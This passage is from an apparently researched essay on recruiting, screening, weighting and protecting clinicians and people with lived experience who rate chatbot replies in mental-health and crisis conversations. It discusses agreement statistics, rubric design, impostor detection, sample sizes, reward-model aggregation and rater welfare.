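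OpenAI used a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists for its work on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 of them wrote ideal responses, analysed the models' responses, rated the safety of those responses, or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

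These experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair but gives no figure corrected for chance, and the correction could make a large difference. If the clinicians called half of the responses desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

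By early 2026, OpenAI had collected far more clinical judgments about health in general. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians gave over 600,000 pieces of feedback on model outputs in two years, an average of about 2,300 each. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* later reported that they had reviewed more than 700,000 responses. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians also wrote the conversations and settled the answers for a newer test, HealthBench Professional.

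Some clinicians give OpenAI advice instead of ratings. ChatGPT can now keep a short note when a user shows signs of danger, so that it can respond more carefully in a later conversation. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when ChatGPT should write these notes and how long it should use them, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

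Developers also mention people with lived experience, but as advisers. In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it is working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They are to share guidance on how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic expects this guidance to inform Claude's training and evaluation. It gets its preference data separately, from what it calls "real people", and doesn't say whether any of them has been through such a crisis.

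In March 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI attended a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office with mental health organisations and people who had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts. According to Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, the non-profit organiser planned to publish three to five best practices and set up a lasting advisory group. Neither plan involves rating responses.

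Independent tests divide the work in a similar way. Dwyer and colleagues built MindBench.ai, an online platform for comparing AI models in mental health, with the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large American organisation that represents people with mental illness and their families. The team's patient advisory board commented on the questions used to describe each chatbot's features, such as its privacy policy. But experts' scores set the standard for good responses. In one example, a client says that their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. The experts gave an average score of −2.14 to answering that professionals are trained to be objective, and 2.14 to recognising that the client expects other people to be shocked. The example includes no scores from people who have had such thoughts.

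People with lived experience commented on the rubric for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and six clinicians supplied the ratings (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). *K-Bench* (2026), another test of high-risk mental health conversations, had a stakeholder panel but also relied on clinicians for its ratings.

Advising can be at least as influential as rating, because a single guideline can change thousands of responses and a single preference label barely changes a reward model. But advisers discuss responses in general, and some problems show up only in a particular reply. The abuse survivors who warned that getting a new phone plan could start an argument were reading a specific answer that recommended it.

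### What clinical training adds

Clinicians have learned to look for features of a reply that most people have no reason to notice. Chi and colleagues, who divided emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing, tested how well lay people could find these features in 90 AI responses to 30 Reddit posts. The lay raters, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific, knew what to look for because they had a simplified version of the clinically trained raters' checklist.

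Two people from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the responses. The table compares the majority vote of the lay raters, usually three per response, with the trained raters' codes where both trained raters agreed.

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | Confirmed instances that lay raters found | Confirmed absences that lay raters recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
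| Soothing | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters saw soothing almost everywhere, even where trained raters found none, but they missed 12 of the 30 confirmed instances of endorsement. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, they rated the default responses 2.73, the friend-style responses 2.87 and the therapist-style responses 2.78. A developer that trained on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the therapist-style responses, which contained less endorsement.

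The comparison favours the trained raters because the standard is whatever both of them marked, so each scores 100% by definition. They often disagreed about endorsement, so a third clinician might also have missed some of the 30 instances. Chi and colleagues also compared average scores for endorsement. The lay raters' averages matched the trained raters' averages with a kappa of 0.41, about the same as the agreement between the two trained raters. This comparison favours the lay group, because averaging removes some of the noise. Training probably helps people spot endorsement, but 30 instances and two trained raters are too few to show by how much.

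Chi and colleagues did not sort the lay raters by whether they had been through the situation in the post. A rater who has been through a bitter divorce might quickly notice that a reply takes one spouse's side, or might be glad of it.

Chi and colleagues accept that a reply can be right to endorse a person's moral judgment when someone has treated that person unfairly. A clinician can see that a reply calls a former boss unfair but can't tell from one post whether the boss was unfair, so identifying the endorsement doesn't establish that the reply is at fault.

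Clinicians also object to advice that goes beyond what a chatbot should give. *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* (Tang, 2026) describes CounselBench, for which 100 mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations of 400 answers to real questions from a public forum. Three AI models wrote 300 of the answers, and therapists wrote the other 100. The professionals rated the AI answers highly for overall quality and empathy, but flagged medical advice that they thought only a licensed professional should give. In a later round, the researchers wrote 120 questions designed to provoke such faults, and in response the models named particular antidepressants and guessed at diagnoses.

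Llama 3.3 had the best ratings on five of the six criteria in CounselBench, yet the professionals flagged it most often for unauthorised medical advice. Professionals' overall impressions can evidently hide a fault that they notice when asked about it directly. Nine AI models that graded the answers with the same rubric missed safety risks that the professionals had identified. Chi and colleagues' two AI judges did better, agreeing with the trained raters' average endorsement ratings with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, but they were newer models and had a different task.

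Some of what clinicians flag reflects the rules of their profession. Norwegian health professionals who work for aid organisations are allowed to give young people advice but not diagnoses. Marita Skjuve and colleagues, from the research institute SINTEF and the University of Oslo, asked 123 young people and 31 health professionals to judge answers to questions that young people had sent to a charity. ChatGPT wrote some of the answers and professionals at a youth information service wrote the others, but the raters didn't know which were which.

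*Mental health study* (Mathisen, 2026) found that both groups rated ChatGPT's answers higher, but the professionals preferred them less strongly. They tended to be more critical of ChatGPT's diagnostic language and didn't always find its answers as validating as a professional's. Skjuve wonders whether ChatGPT seemed more practical partly because it doesn't have to follow the professionals' rules. If a reply says a teenager's trouble sounds like social anxiety, the teenager might like having something to look up, while a professional might see the reply as a guess based on four sentences.

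This study has an advantage over most of the others, because both groups judged the same answers. But the groups differed in age as well as training, and a young person may never have had the problem in the question. Nobody asked the professionals to look for factual errors, so the study didn't test what they are presumably best at. In a follow-up the researchers had not yet published, people who knew who had written each answer seemed to prefer the professionals' answers.

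### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

If clinical training gives people a shared standard, clinicians should rate the same reply similarly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this with three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). The psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

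| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |

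Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists agreed least about harm and boundaries, the subjects on which a developer would most want their opinion. For comparison, the ICCs for single lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, although they answered different questions.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of what a good reply is. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was content with most replies that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C thought a reply had to suit the person's culture, and that a chatbot should say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

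Rater C's last requirement produced the widest disagreement. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to be a therapist, and gave 170 replies a 4. C gave 163 of those 170 a 2.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works for any number of raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For the boundaries factor, it was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists probably ranked the replies somewhat similarly. The negative alpha more likely reflects that some psychiatrists scored much more strictly than others.

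Preference labels would hide some of this disagreement, because they wouldn't record that C thought nearly every reply failed on boundaries. They could also give C's view more influence than its share of the panel. Suppose two replies differ only in whether they remind the user that the chatbot is an AI. A and B choose at random, and C always picks the reply with the reminder. Two-thirds of the labels then favour the reminder, and a reward model that fits them exactly scores that reply 0.69 points higher. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn to add reminders because one of the three psychiatrists preferred them.

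C's view of harm is less clear. C's average scores on the two harm factors were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the replies as the most dangerous, but the rubric in the paper's appendix reserves a severity score of 5 for replies with "no foreseeable harm". If C followed that rubric, C thought the replies were almost harmless but still inadequate, which makes C look less like a generally strict rater.

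The psychiatrists disagreed more about some topics than others. Their scores for a reply differed from their own average by a mean of 0.46 points when the reply was about ADHD and 0.60 when it was about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 would differ from their average by a mean of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 by 0.67. Disagreement of this size is modest on a five-point scale. The ICCs are probably low in part because the replies were similar in quality, which left few real differences for the psychiatrists to agree about.

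Jafari and colleagues chose the three raters for their different specialties and approaches, so another three might have agreed more. But when the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. The poll is weak evidence because it took place during a talk about disagreement, but it suggests that the original three weren't unusual.

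### When averaging helps

Jafari told Stanford that averaging the scores of experts who disagree, however many there are, steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all". If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither gave. More raters would make the average more stable. By the formula used earlier for the survivors' ratings, using nine psychiatrists instead of one would raise the ICC for all factors together from 0.27 to about 0.77. But the average would still depend on how many people like A and how many like C the developer happened to recruit.

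Averages can still be useful for deciding which of two chatbots is better. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience. The researchers adapted four of the five scales from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They held no calibration session, because they wanted separate professional opinions.

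Individual experts agreed poorly with one another. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for empathy, partnership, drawing out the client's reasons for change, and overall quality. It was only 0.03 for how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against changing. The experts described the AI clients as compliant and formal, so the counsellors had few such arguments to soften, which probably explains the very low agreement on that skill.

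For the other four scales, the ICC rose to between 0.79 and 0.84 for averaged ratings. Those figures fit an average over all 15 experts, but each session had only eight to ten ratings. With nine, the same formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. The averaged ratings were still reliable enough to distinguish between the counsellors. When the researchers gave one AI model structured instructions instead of minimal ones, the experts' overall ratings rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). A developer could therefore learn which version of a chatbot clinicians prefer from a panel whose individual members agree poorly, but a single clinician's ratings would be much less reliable.

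All four AI models that Kiuchi and colleagues tested gave the same sessions higher overall ratings than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points. The models often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning where the experts saw shallow reflection of the client's feelings. Giving the same score every time didn't bring a model's ratings closer to the experts' ratings.

Some disagreement comes from what raters don't know about the person who wrote the message. Psychiatrist B said that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. Borgohain and Mariathas found that in HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement a little by telling raters the person's age or whether they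 live alone. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would remain.

### What a narrow rubric achieves

Clinicians agreed much more in the VERA-MH study. AI models played people at different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots, and three of the six clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 across all five aspects, compared with 0.15 overall for the three psychiatrists in the other study. The studies used different scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large.

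The clinicians were trained and calibrated beforehand, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. The rating form probably helped at least as much. It had 30 specific items, so the clinicians didn't have to rate a harm's severity from 1 to 5. They checked, for example, whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when the user seemed at risk, or had given a crisis contact that worked at any hour. One serious failure was enough for the worst rating. In 144 of 270 ratings of how chatbots confirmed risk, clinicians gave the worst rating because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe.

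The rubric also settles how serious it is for a chatbot not to say that it is an AI, the question that divided psychiatrists A and C. It classifies this failure as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", a rating that C would have had to give while believing the failure was more serious. Agreement of this kind shows that clinicians can apply a decision consistently, but not that the decision was right. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria seem to have worked in a similar way, since its physicians were about equally strict, while A's and C's average scores for boundaries were 1.69 points apart.

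A narrow rubric therefore moves much of the influence from the raters to the people who write it. VERA-MH's developers gave some of that influence to people with lived experience of mental health troubles or suicidal thoughts by taking their comments in surveys and meetings. Consulting them in this way fits well with Harding's view that marginalised lives are most valuable as a source of questions. Bentley and colleagues don't say which comments changed the rubric, so it is hard to tell how much influence these people had.

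Even with this preparation, the three clinicians did not all agree on 25% of the ratings, and on 34% of those about guiding the user to human care. When two clinicians differed, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Clinicians rating how the chatbot guided the user to human care had to judge whether it had dealt with the user's reasons for not seeking help, which is harder than checking whether it had named a helpline.

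All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, which employed most of the researchers. Colleagues who trained together may share assumptions that clinicians elsewhere would question. Bentley and colleagues call for outside validation of later versions. A panel from several countries and services would be a harder test of the rubric.

### Which criteria clinicians rate well

Clinicians' strengths seem to depend on how specific the question is as well as on its subject.

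| Object of the rating | How well clinicians seem to rate it |
|---|---|
| Facts | Probably well within their own field, though nobody in these studies checked them against an independent answer |
| Safety | Well when they check for specific steps or omissions, poorly when they estimate how harmful a reply is |
| Tone | Individually they agree little about warmth and empathy |
| Feeling understood | Untested against the ratings of people seeking support |
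| Actionability | They know what a treatment or service requires, but not what a particular person can manage |

Clinicians' education supports using them to check facts more strongly than these studies do. The psychiatrists agreed poorly even on whether replies were correct, perhaps because the replies contained few plain errors, or because "correct" in psychiatry often means consistent with one of several accepted approaches. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." A pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact has a much firmer standard.

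A clinician's safety rating records whether a reply follows accepted practice, but doesn't show that the reply would keep anyone alive. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, even though they had met the patients. Accepted practice is still a sensible standard, because nobody has a better one and a missing crisis number is an obvious fault. But a developer has little reason to let one clinician's general sense of danger overrule another's.

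Developers have no evidence that clinicians can judge a reply's tone, or whether it makes the recipient feel understood, as the recipient would. The communication experts matched support seekers' ratings less well than crowdworkers did, but they were not clinicians. Therapists might do better because they watch how people react every day. Researchers could test this by adding a group of therapists to the proposed test with people who have lost a job or a spouse.

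Judging whether a patient could act on a reply takes some knowledge that clinicians have and some that patients have. A psychiatrist can confirm that a reply recommends the right clinic for someone with panic attacks, but a person who has had them may point out that the clinic only takes bookings by phone and that they couldn't make the call.

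## How to recruit, weight and protect raters with lived experience

People who have been through a particular situation are usually a small share of a recruitment platform's users. A developer that advertises for them also gives other users a reason to claim the experience falsely.

### Screening without revealing the answer

Prakash and colleagues dealt with this by not saying whom they were looking for. They paid 1,133 people on Prolific $0.40 each to take a short survey about bad experiences with technology. The survey did not mention partner abuse, but open questions asked what had happened and whether a stranger, a friend or a partner had done it. The researchers read the answers and identified 141 people whose partners had abused them through technology. They invited all 141 to rate chatbot responses, and 114, about one in ten of the people screened, gave usable ratings.

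The rating survey paid $3.50, or $14 an hour. At these rates, screening cost up to about $450, slightly more than the $400 that the 114 survivors earned for their ratings. But the screening also found hundreds of people who had not reported partner abuse. For roughly another $400, 114 of them could have rated the same answers and provided the comparison group the study lacked.

Vowels and colleagues instead ran three surveys on Prolific, each about one named experience. Naming the experience warns people about the topic before they take part, but it also shows anyone willing to lie which experience to claim.

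In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) measured how many people lie to qualify for a paid survey. They offered to pay 2,275 American adults to complete a one-minute questionnaire about vaccines. When payment didn't depend on having had a recent flu vaccine, 52% said they had had one. When only vaccinated people could take part, the figure rose to 62% or 63%. When only unvaccinated people could, it fell to between 42% and 47%. The researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people had lied. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not increase lying, so keeping pay low probably does little to prevent it.

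When an experience is rare, even a modest rate of lying can mean that most of the raters recruited for it are impostors. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have lost a partner, and that 15% of the other 900 falsely claim to have done so. Of the 235 people who then appear to be bereaved, 135, or 57%, are impostors. The subtitle of *Lie for a Dime* (2017), which reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, describes the same situation, in which most screening answers are honest but most participants are impostors. The studies also found that people learned from earlier rejections what researchers wanted. A developer should therefore screen people once for many experiences and keep the answers, instead of asking them again for each new project.

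Researchers who look for impostors often find them. Gray, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, cite a review of 23 studies that described their attempts to detect impostors. Eighteen had found some, and the share of participants judged fraudulent ranged from 3% to 94%. Researchers may check for fraud because they already suspect it, so these figures don't show how common it is in general. *A call for action on imposter participants* reports that, beyond surveys, impostors also join the lived experience groups that advise researchers on young people's mental health.

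Gray and colleagues suggest asking some eligibility questions in both the screening and the main survey, and looking into any inconsistencies. They also list warning signs, such as a rush of sign-ups overnight or someone who can't name the town where they claim to work. A developer could similarly ask people who say they have claimed unemployment benefit what they had to do each week to keep receiving it. People who have claimed it could help write such questions, since they know which details someone who hasn't would get wrong. But a vague answer doesn't prove fraud, since a widow, for example, may not want to describe her husband's death to a company.

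An AI model can now write a convincing account of almost any experience. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that answered surveys much as a person would and evaded detection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this doesn't show such agents could go undetected on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, so they have a stake in the question. Their argument also applies less well to a real person with an established account who asks a chatbot to invent a bereavement. Prakash and colleagues included attention checks and questions designed to detect AI use in both their screening survey and their main survey, and removed 189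 responses from the first and five from the second.

### What to record about each rater

The screening should record when the experience happened, how severe it was and how it turned out. Vowels and colleagues show that people will answer such questions in some detail, in questionnaires of 20 to 30 items. People who had experienced partner violence said whether it had ever caused injuries that needed medical attention, and people who had harmed themselves said how old they were when they started and what had helped them stop.

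For job loss, a developer could ask when the rater last lost a job, how long they were out of work, whether they fell behind on rent, whether they claimed benefits, and whether they are working now. The last answer matters because people who have found work again may judge someone still unemployed more harshly, as the experiments on compassion suggest. Whether the situation has ended matters for illness too, since former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did.

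These details also let the developer correct its sample. If most of its raters found a new job within a month, it can look for people who took a year. Such an imbalance could easily arise. About 76% of Vowels and colleagues' participants worked full-time, and only about 7% were unemployed or in the "other" category. Online platforms will still miss some people, so a developer might have to recruit some raters through advice centres or support groups.

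### How many raters a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters who have lost a job choose differently from raters who haven't. It expects 50% of one group and 60% of the other to prefer replies with practical steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual threshold for significance, it needs the following number of independent judgments from each group:

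n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The rest of the formula compares the random variation in the two groups' choices with the size of the difference.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because someone who likes practical steps in one reply tends to like them in the next. If each rater makes 10 judgments and any two of a rater's judgments have a correlation of 0.1, the developer has to multiply 384 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, and so needs about 730 judgments from 73 raters in each group. At the rate Prakash and colleagues achieved, it would have to screen about 730 people to find 73 usable raters with the experience. The table shows how these numbers change with the number of judgments per rater.

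| Judgments per rater | Judgments needed per group | Raters needed per group | People to screen for the experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 538 | 108 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 730 | 73 | 730 |
| 20 | 1,114 | 56 | 560 |
| 40 | 1,882 | 47 | 470 |

A developer who asked each rater for 40 judgments instead of 10 would need only 26 fewer raters with lived experience, but each would read four times as many replies about a very hard period of their life. Ten seems reasonable for painful subjects. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, though, and the developer should estimate it in a pilot. If it were 0.3, a study with ten judgments per rater would need about 142 raters in each group.

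The developer would need 73 raters in each category if it also wanted to compare people who are out of work now with people who have found new jobs. The judgments should also cover many pairs of replies, because the developer would learn little about other pairs from 730 judgments of a single one.

Impostors make a difference between experienced and inexperienced raters much harder to detect. If 57% of the raters who claim to have lost a job never did, and they choose as other inexperienced raters do, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4, and the developer needs more than five times as many judgments to detect it. Careful screening therefore offsets some of its own cost by reducing the number of judgments needed. A study may also find no difference only because it failed to keep impostors out.

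### Whose labels count, and for how much

If the two groups choose differently, the developer has to decide how to combine their labels. Suppose 70% of raters with lived experience prefer reply B to reply A, and 40% of the other raters do. If 10% of all raters have lived experience, B gets 43% of the labels (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%) and loses. The table shows the scores a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn if it fitted the labels exactly.

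| Labels used to fit the reward model | Share preferring B | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters only | 70% | +0.85 |
| Inexperienced raters only | 40% | −0.41 |
| All labels, pooled as they come | 43% | −0.28 |
| All labels, weighted so that each group counts for half | 55% | +0.20 |

Pooling gives experienced raters 10% of the influence only because they make up 10% of the pool. But if A and B are replies to someone who has just lost a job, the real recipients will all have lost a job, so the pool poorly represents the people the replies are for.

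Pooling also discards how much a reply matters to each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. A model trained on their preferences mentions the grant less, which makes the chatbot slightly better for most users but badly fails those who can't afford college without the grant. Suppose that mentioning the grant raises a reply's value by 20 points for one student in ten and lowers it by 1 point for each of the others. Mentioning it would then add 1.1 points per student on average, but nine labels in ten would favor leaving it out.

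Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply. Suppose that 60% of raters like A best, then B, then C, and the other 40% like B best, then C, then A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so it averages 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and wins, even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would win, so a developer could change the winner by adding a weak reply to the comparison.

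The same example shows why raters might not answer honestly. If the 60% pretend to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Raters paid by the task have little reason to do this, but an organised group that cares strongly about how chatbots treat its members might. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

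A reward model may also overstate the majority's preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted about as large a score gap when annotators disagreed about the replies as when they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice. A real reward model might therefore favor A over B much more strongly than the −0.28 in the table suggests. To see the split, the developer has to keep and examine each rater's labels.

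#### Reweighting

To make the two groups count equally, the developer in the example would have to count each experienced rater's label nine times. B ties if experienced raters have a third of the total weight and wins if they have more. Because the weight decides the outcome, the developer needs to justify it, for example by the share of likely users who are in the situation.

Weighting also makes the result less certain. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labels, 100 of them from raters with lived experience. Counting those 100 nine times makes the whole set only as informative as 360 equally weighted labels, by a standard approximation. If just 10 people supplied the 100 labels, their individual quirks would also count nine times. Recruiting more raters with lived experience is better than weighting when the developer can afford it.

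#### Separate reward models

A developer could instead train a reward model on experienced raters' labels and use it only for replies to people in that situation. This suits disagreements that averaging can't resolve, such as whether to mention an afterlife to the bereaved. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that averaging can fail the same person in several ways if they have minority preferences about formality, detail and style.

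Separate models need many more labels from groups that are already hard to recruit. A single reward model that takes as input whether each rater had the experience would need fewer. It could learn from everyone that clear writing is better, and from experienced raters that a particular phrase is hurtful. No published study seems to have compared either approach with pooling the ratings of people who have and haven't been through an event.

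#### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose judgment should count, as if choosing a jury. They trained software on the large survey of online toxicity described earlier to predict how each participant would rate a new comment. The predictions use the comment's wording and the participant's demographic groups and previous ratings. The developer fills, say, 12 seats by specifying what kind of person should sit in each. The software draws many juries that match the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's verdict.

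Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for software that predicts how each juror would rate a comment's toxicity. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the dataset's usual mix, which changed 14% of the software's decisions about which comments were toxic. On a scale from 0 to 4, the software's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that made the same prediction for everyone.

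A developer could use the same method to reserve seats for people who have lost a job whenever a message is about job loss. In the example, a jury with eight experienced members out of 12 would give B about 60% of its votes on average. Because the software models individuals, the developer could also see how much experienced raters disagree. Modelling individuals seems wiser than modelling "a bereaved person" in general, since demographics barely help to predict how a new rater will judge.

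But jury learning can't produce opinions that nobody supplied. The software doesn't allow seats for a group with too few people in the data, and it can't seat bereaved people if nobody recorded who was bereaved. When a small group gets many more seats than its share of the data, the jury repeats the same few people's predicted opinions. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxicity ratings, so someone would have to check whether it predicts choices between two supportive replies equally well.

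#### Different raters for different criteria

The developer could also divide the criteria among raters so that each group judges what it is likely to know about. Specialists would check facts, raters with lived experience would judge whether someone could act on the response, and support seekers would say whether they felt understood.

The ratings still have to be combined carefully. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooling labels collected under different instructions creates the same problem as pooling labels from different people. In their example, an Anthropic dataset, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained without a record of which instruction each rater followed learns a blend of the two. Their alternative model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number, and it detected where the two instructions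 conflicted. Keeping a separate score for each criterion would avoid hiding the conflict.

The developer should probably set a minimum standard for facts and specific safety steps instead of counting them towards a total score. The abuse survivors rated Aimee's answers easiest to follow, but the experts found them unsafe most often, so in a total score, high marks for actionability could outweigh a missing warning. Raters with lived experience should still be able to flag dangers that the specialists' checklist omits.

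### Distress and the right to stop

Research on trauma surveys offers some reassurance about asking survivors to relive an ordeal. *Does it hurt to ask?*, a meta-analysis, found that participants reported some distress, and more if they had a history of trauma or symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but generally did not regret taking part. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites another meta-analysis, in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects, though the figure varied greatly between studies.

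Most participants in *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, a study of teenagers bereaved by suicide or other traumatic deaths, reported no distress from taking part and found it helpful. People who expected to be upset may have declined to join these studies, which would make taking part seem less upsetting than it is.

*Does trauma survey research cause more distress than other types* avoids part of this problem by randomly assigning patients in treatment for PTSD to questionnaires about either trauma or something else. Those who answered questions about trauma felt sadder and more tense. Sadness after a questionnaire is not the same as lasting harm, but a developer shouldn't tell raters that the task carries no risk.

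Rating can also go on much longer than a survey. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, describes PTSD and dependence on drugs or alcohol. *Locating Risk* (2025) also lists secondary trauma, burnout and violations of privacy among the harms researchers have documented in such work. Much of the material these workers handle is violent. A chatbot's condolences are usually kind, but the messages raters must read first may describe a suicide or a beating, and may remind raters with lived experience of what they went through.

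The most common way to protect raters is to limit their exposure to harmful content. UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* calls for strict time limits on moderating such content. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, clear ways to opt out and sharing difficult tasks across a team. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), which draws lessons from content moderators for people who test AI models by provoking them, notes that moderators tend to become desensitised over time. Desensitisation may protect raters, but it would distort their ratings, so short sessions are better for both the raters and the data.

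Raters need to be free to stop. A researcher who worked on *Does it hurt to ask?* told the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that participants in well-run research are safe and can leave at any time. A rater who would lose the whole fee by leaving doesn't have that freedom in practice, so the developer should pay for the full session even if the rater stops after two replies. It should also let raters skip a message without giving a reason. *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents* describes a study in which researchers checked that participants understood they could skip questions, for example by asking whether they could say "pass". Only three of the 186 participants judged the experience negatively.

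### Consent, privacy and pay

Hiding the purpose of the screening keeps out impostors, but after screening, the developer should tell each person what the messages are about and ask for consent before showing any. This warning may itself reduce distress. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, university students who had had unwanted sexual experiences reported no more drawbacks from a survey on sexual trauma than other students did. The researchers suggest that clear warnings in the advertisements and information sheets may have helped. Prakash and colleagues also chose wording that was unlikely to upset survivors and checked every chatbot answer before showing it to them.

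A list of people who have been suicidal or fled a violent partner is dangerous if it leaks. The recruitment platform could hold raters' names, while the developer keeps only a code for each rater, their labels and the few facts it needs about their experience. Even an email about the task could endanger someone whose partner reads their messages. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that checking identities can conflict with privacy. Asking bereaved raters for a death certificate would catch some impostors, but it would also put off many of the people a developer most wants to hear from.

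Jury learning creates a further risk that raters will be identified, because its interface displays each juror's background and all their previous ratings. That might be acceptable for opinions about rude comments, but when raters have described an overdose or a miscarriage, the developer should show results only for groups large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

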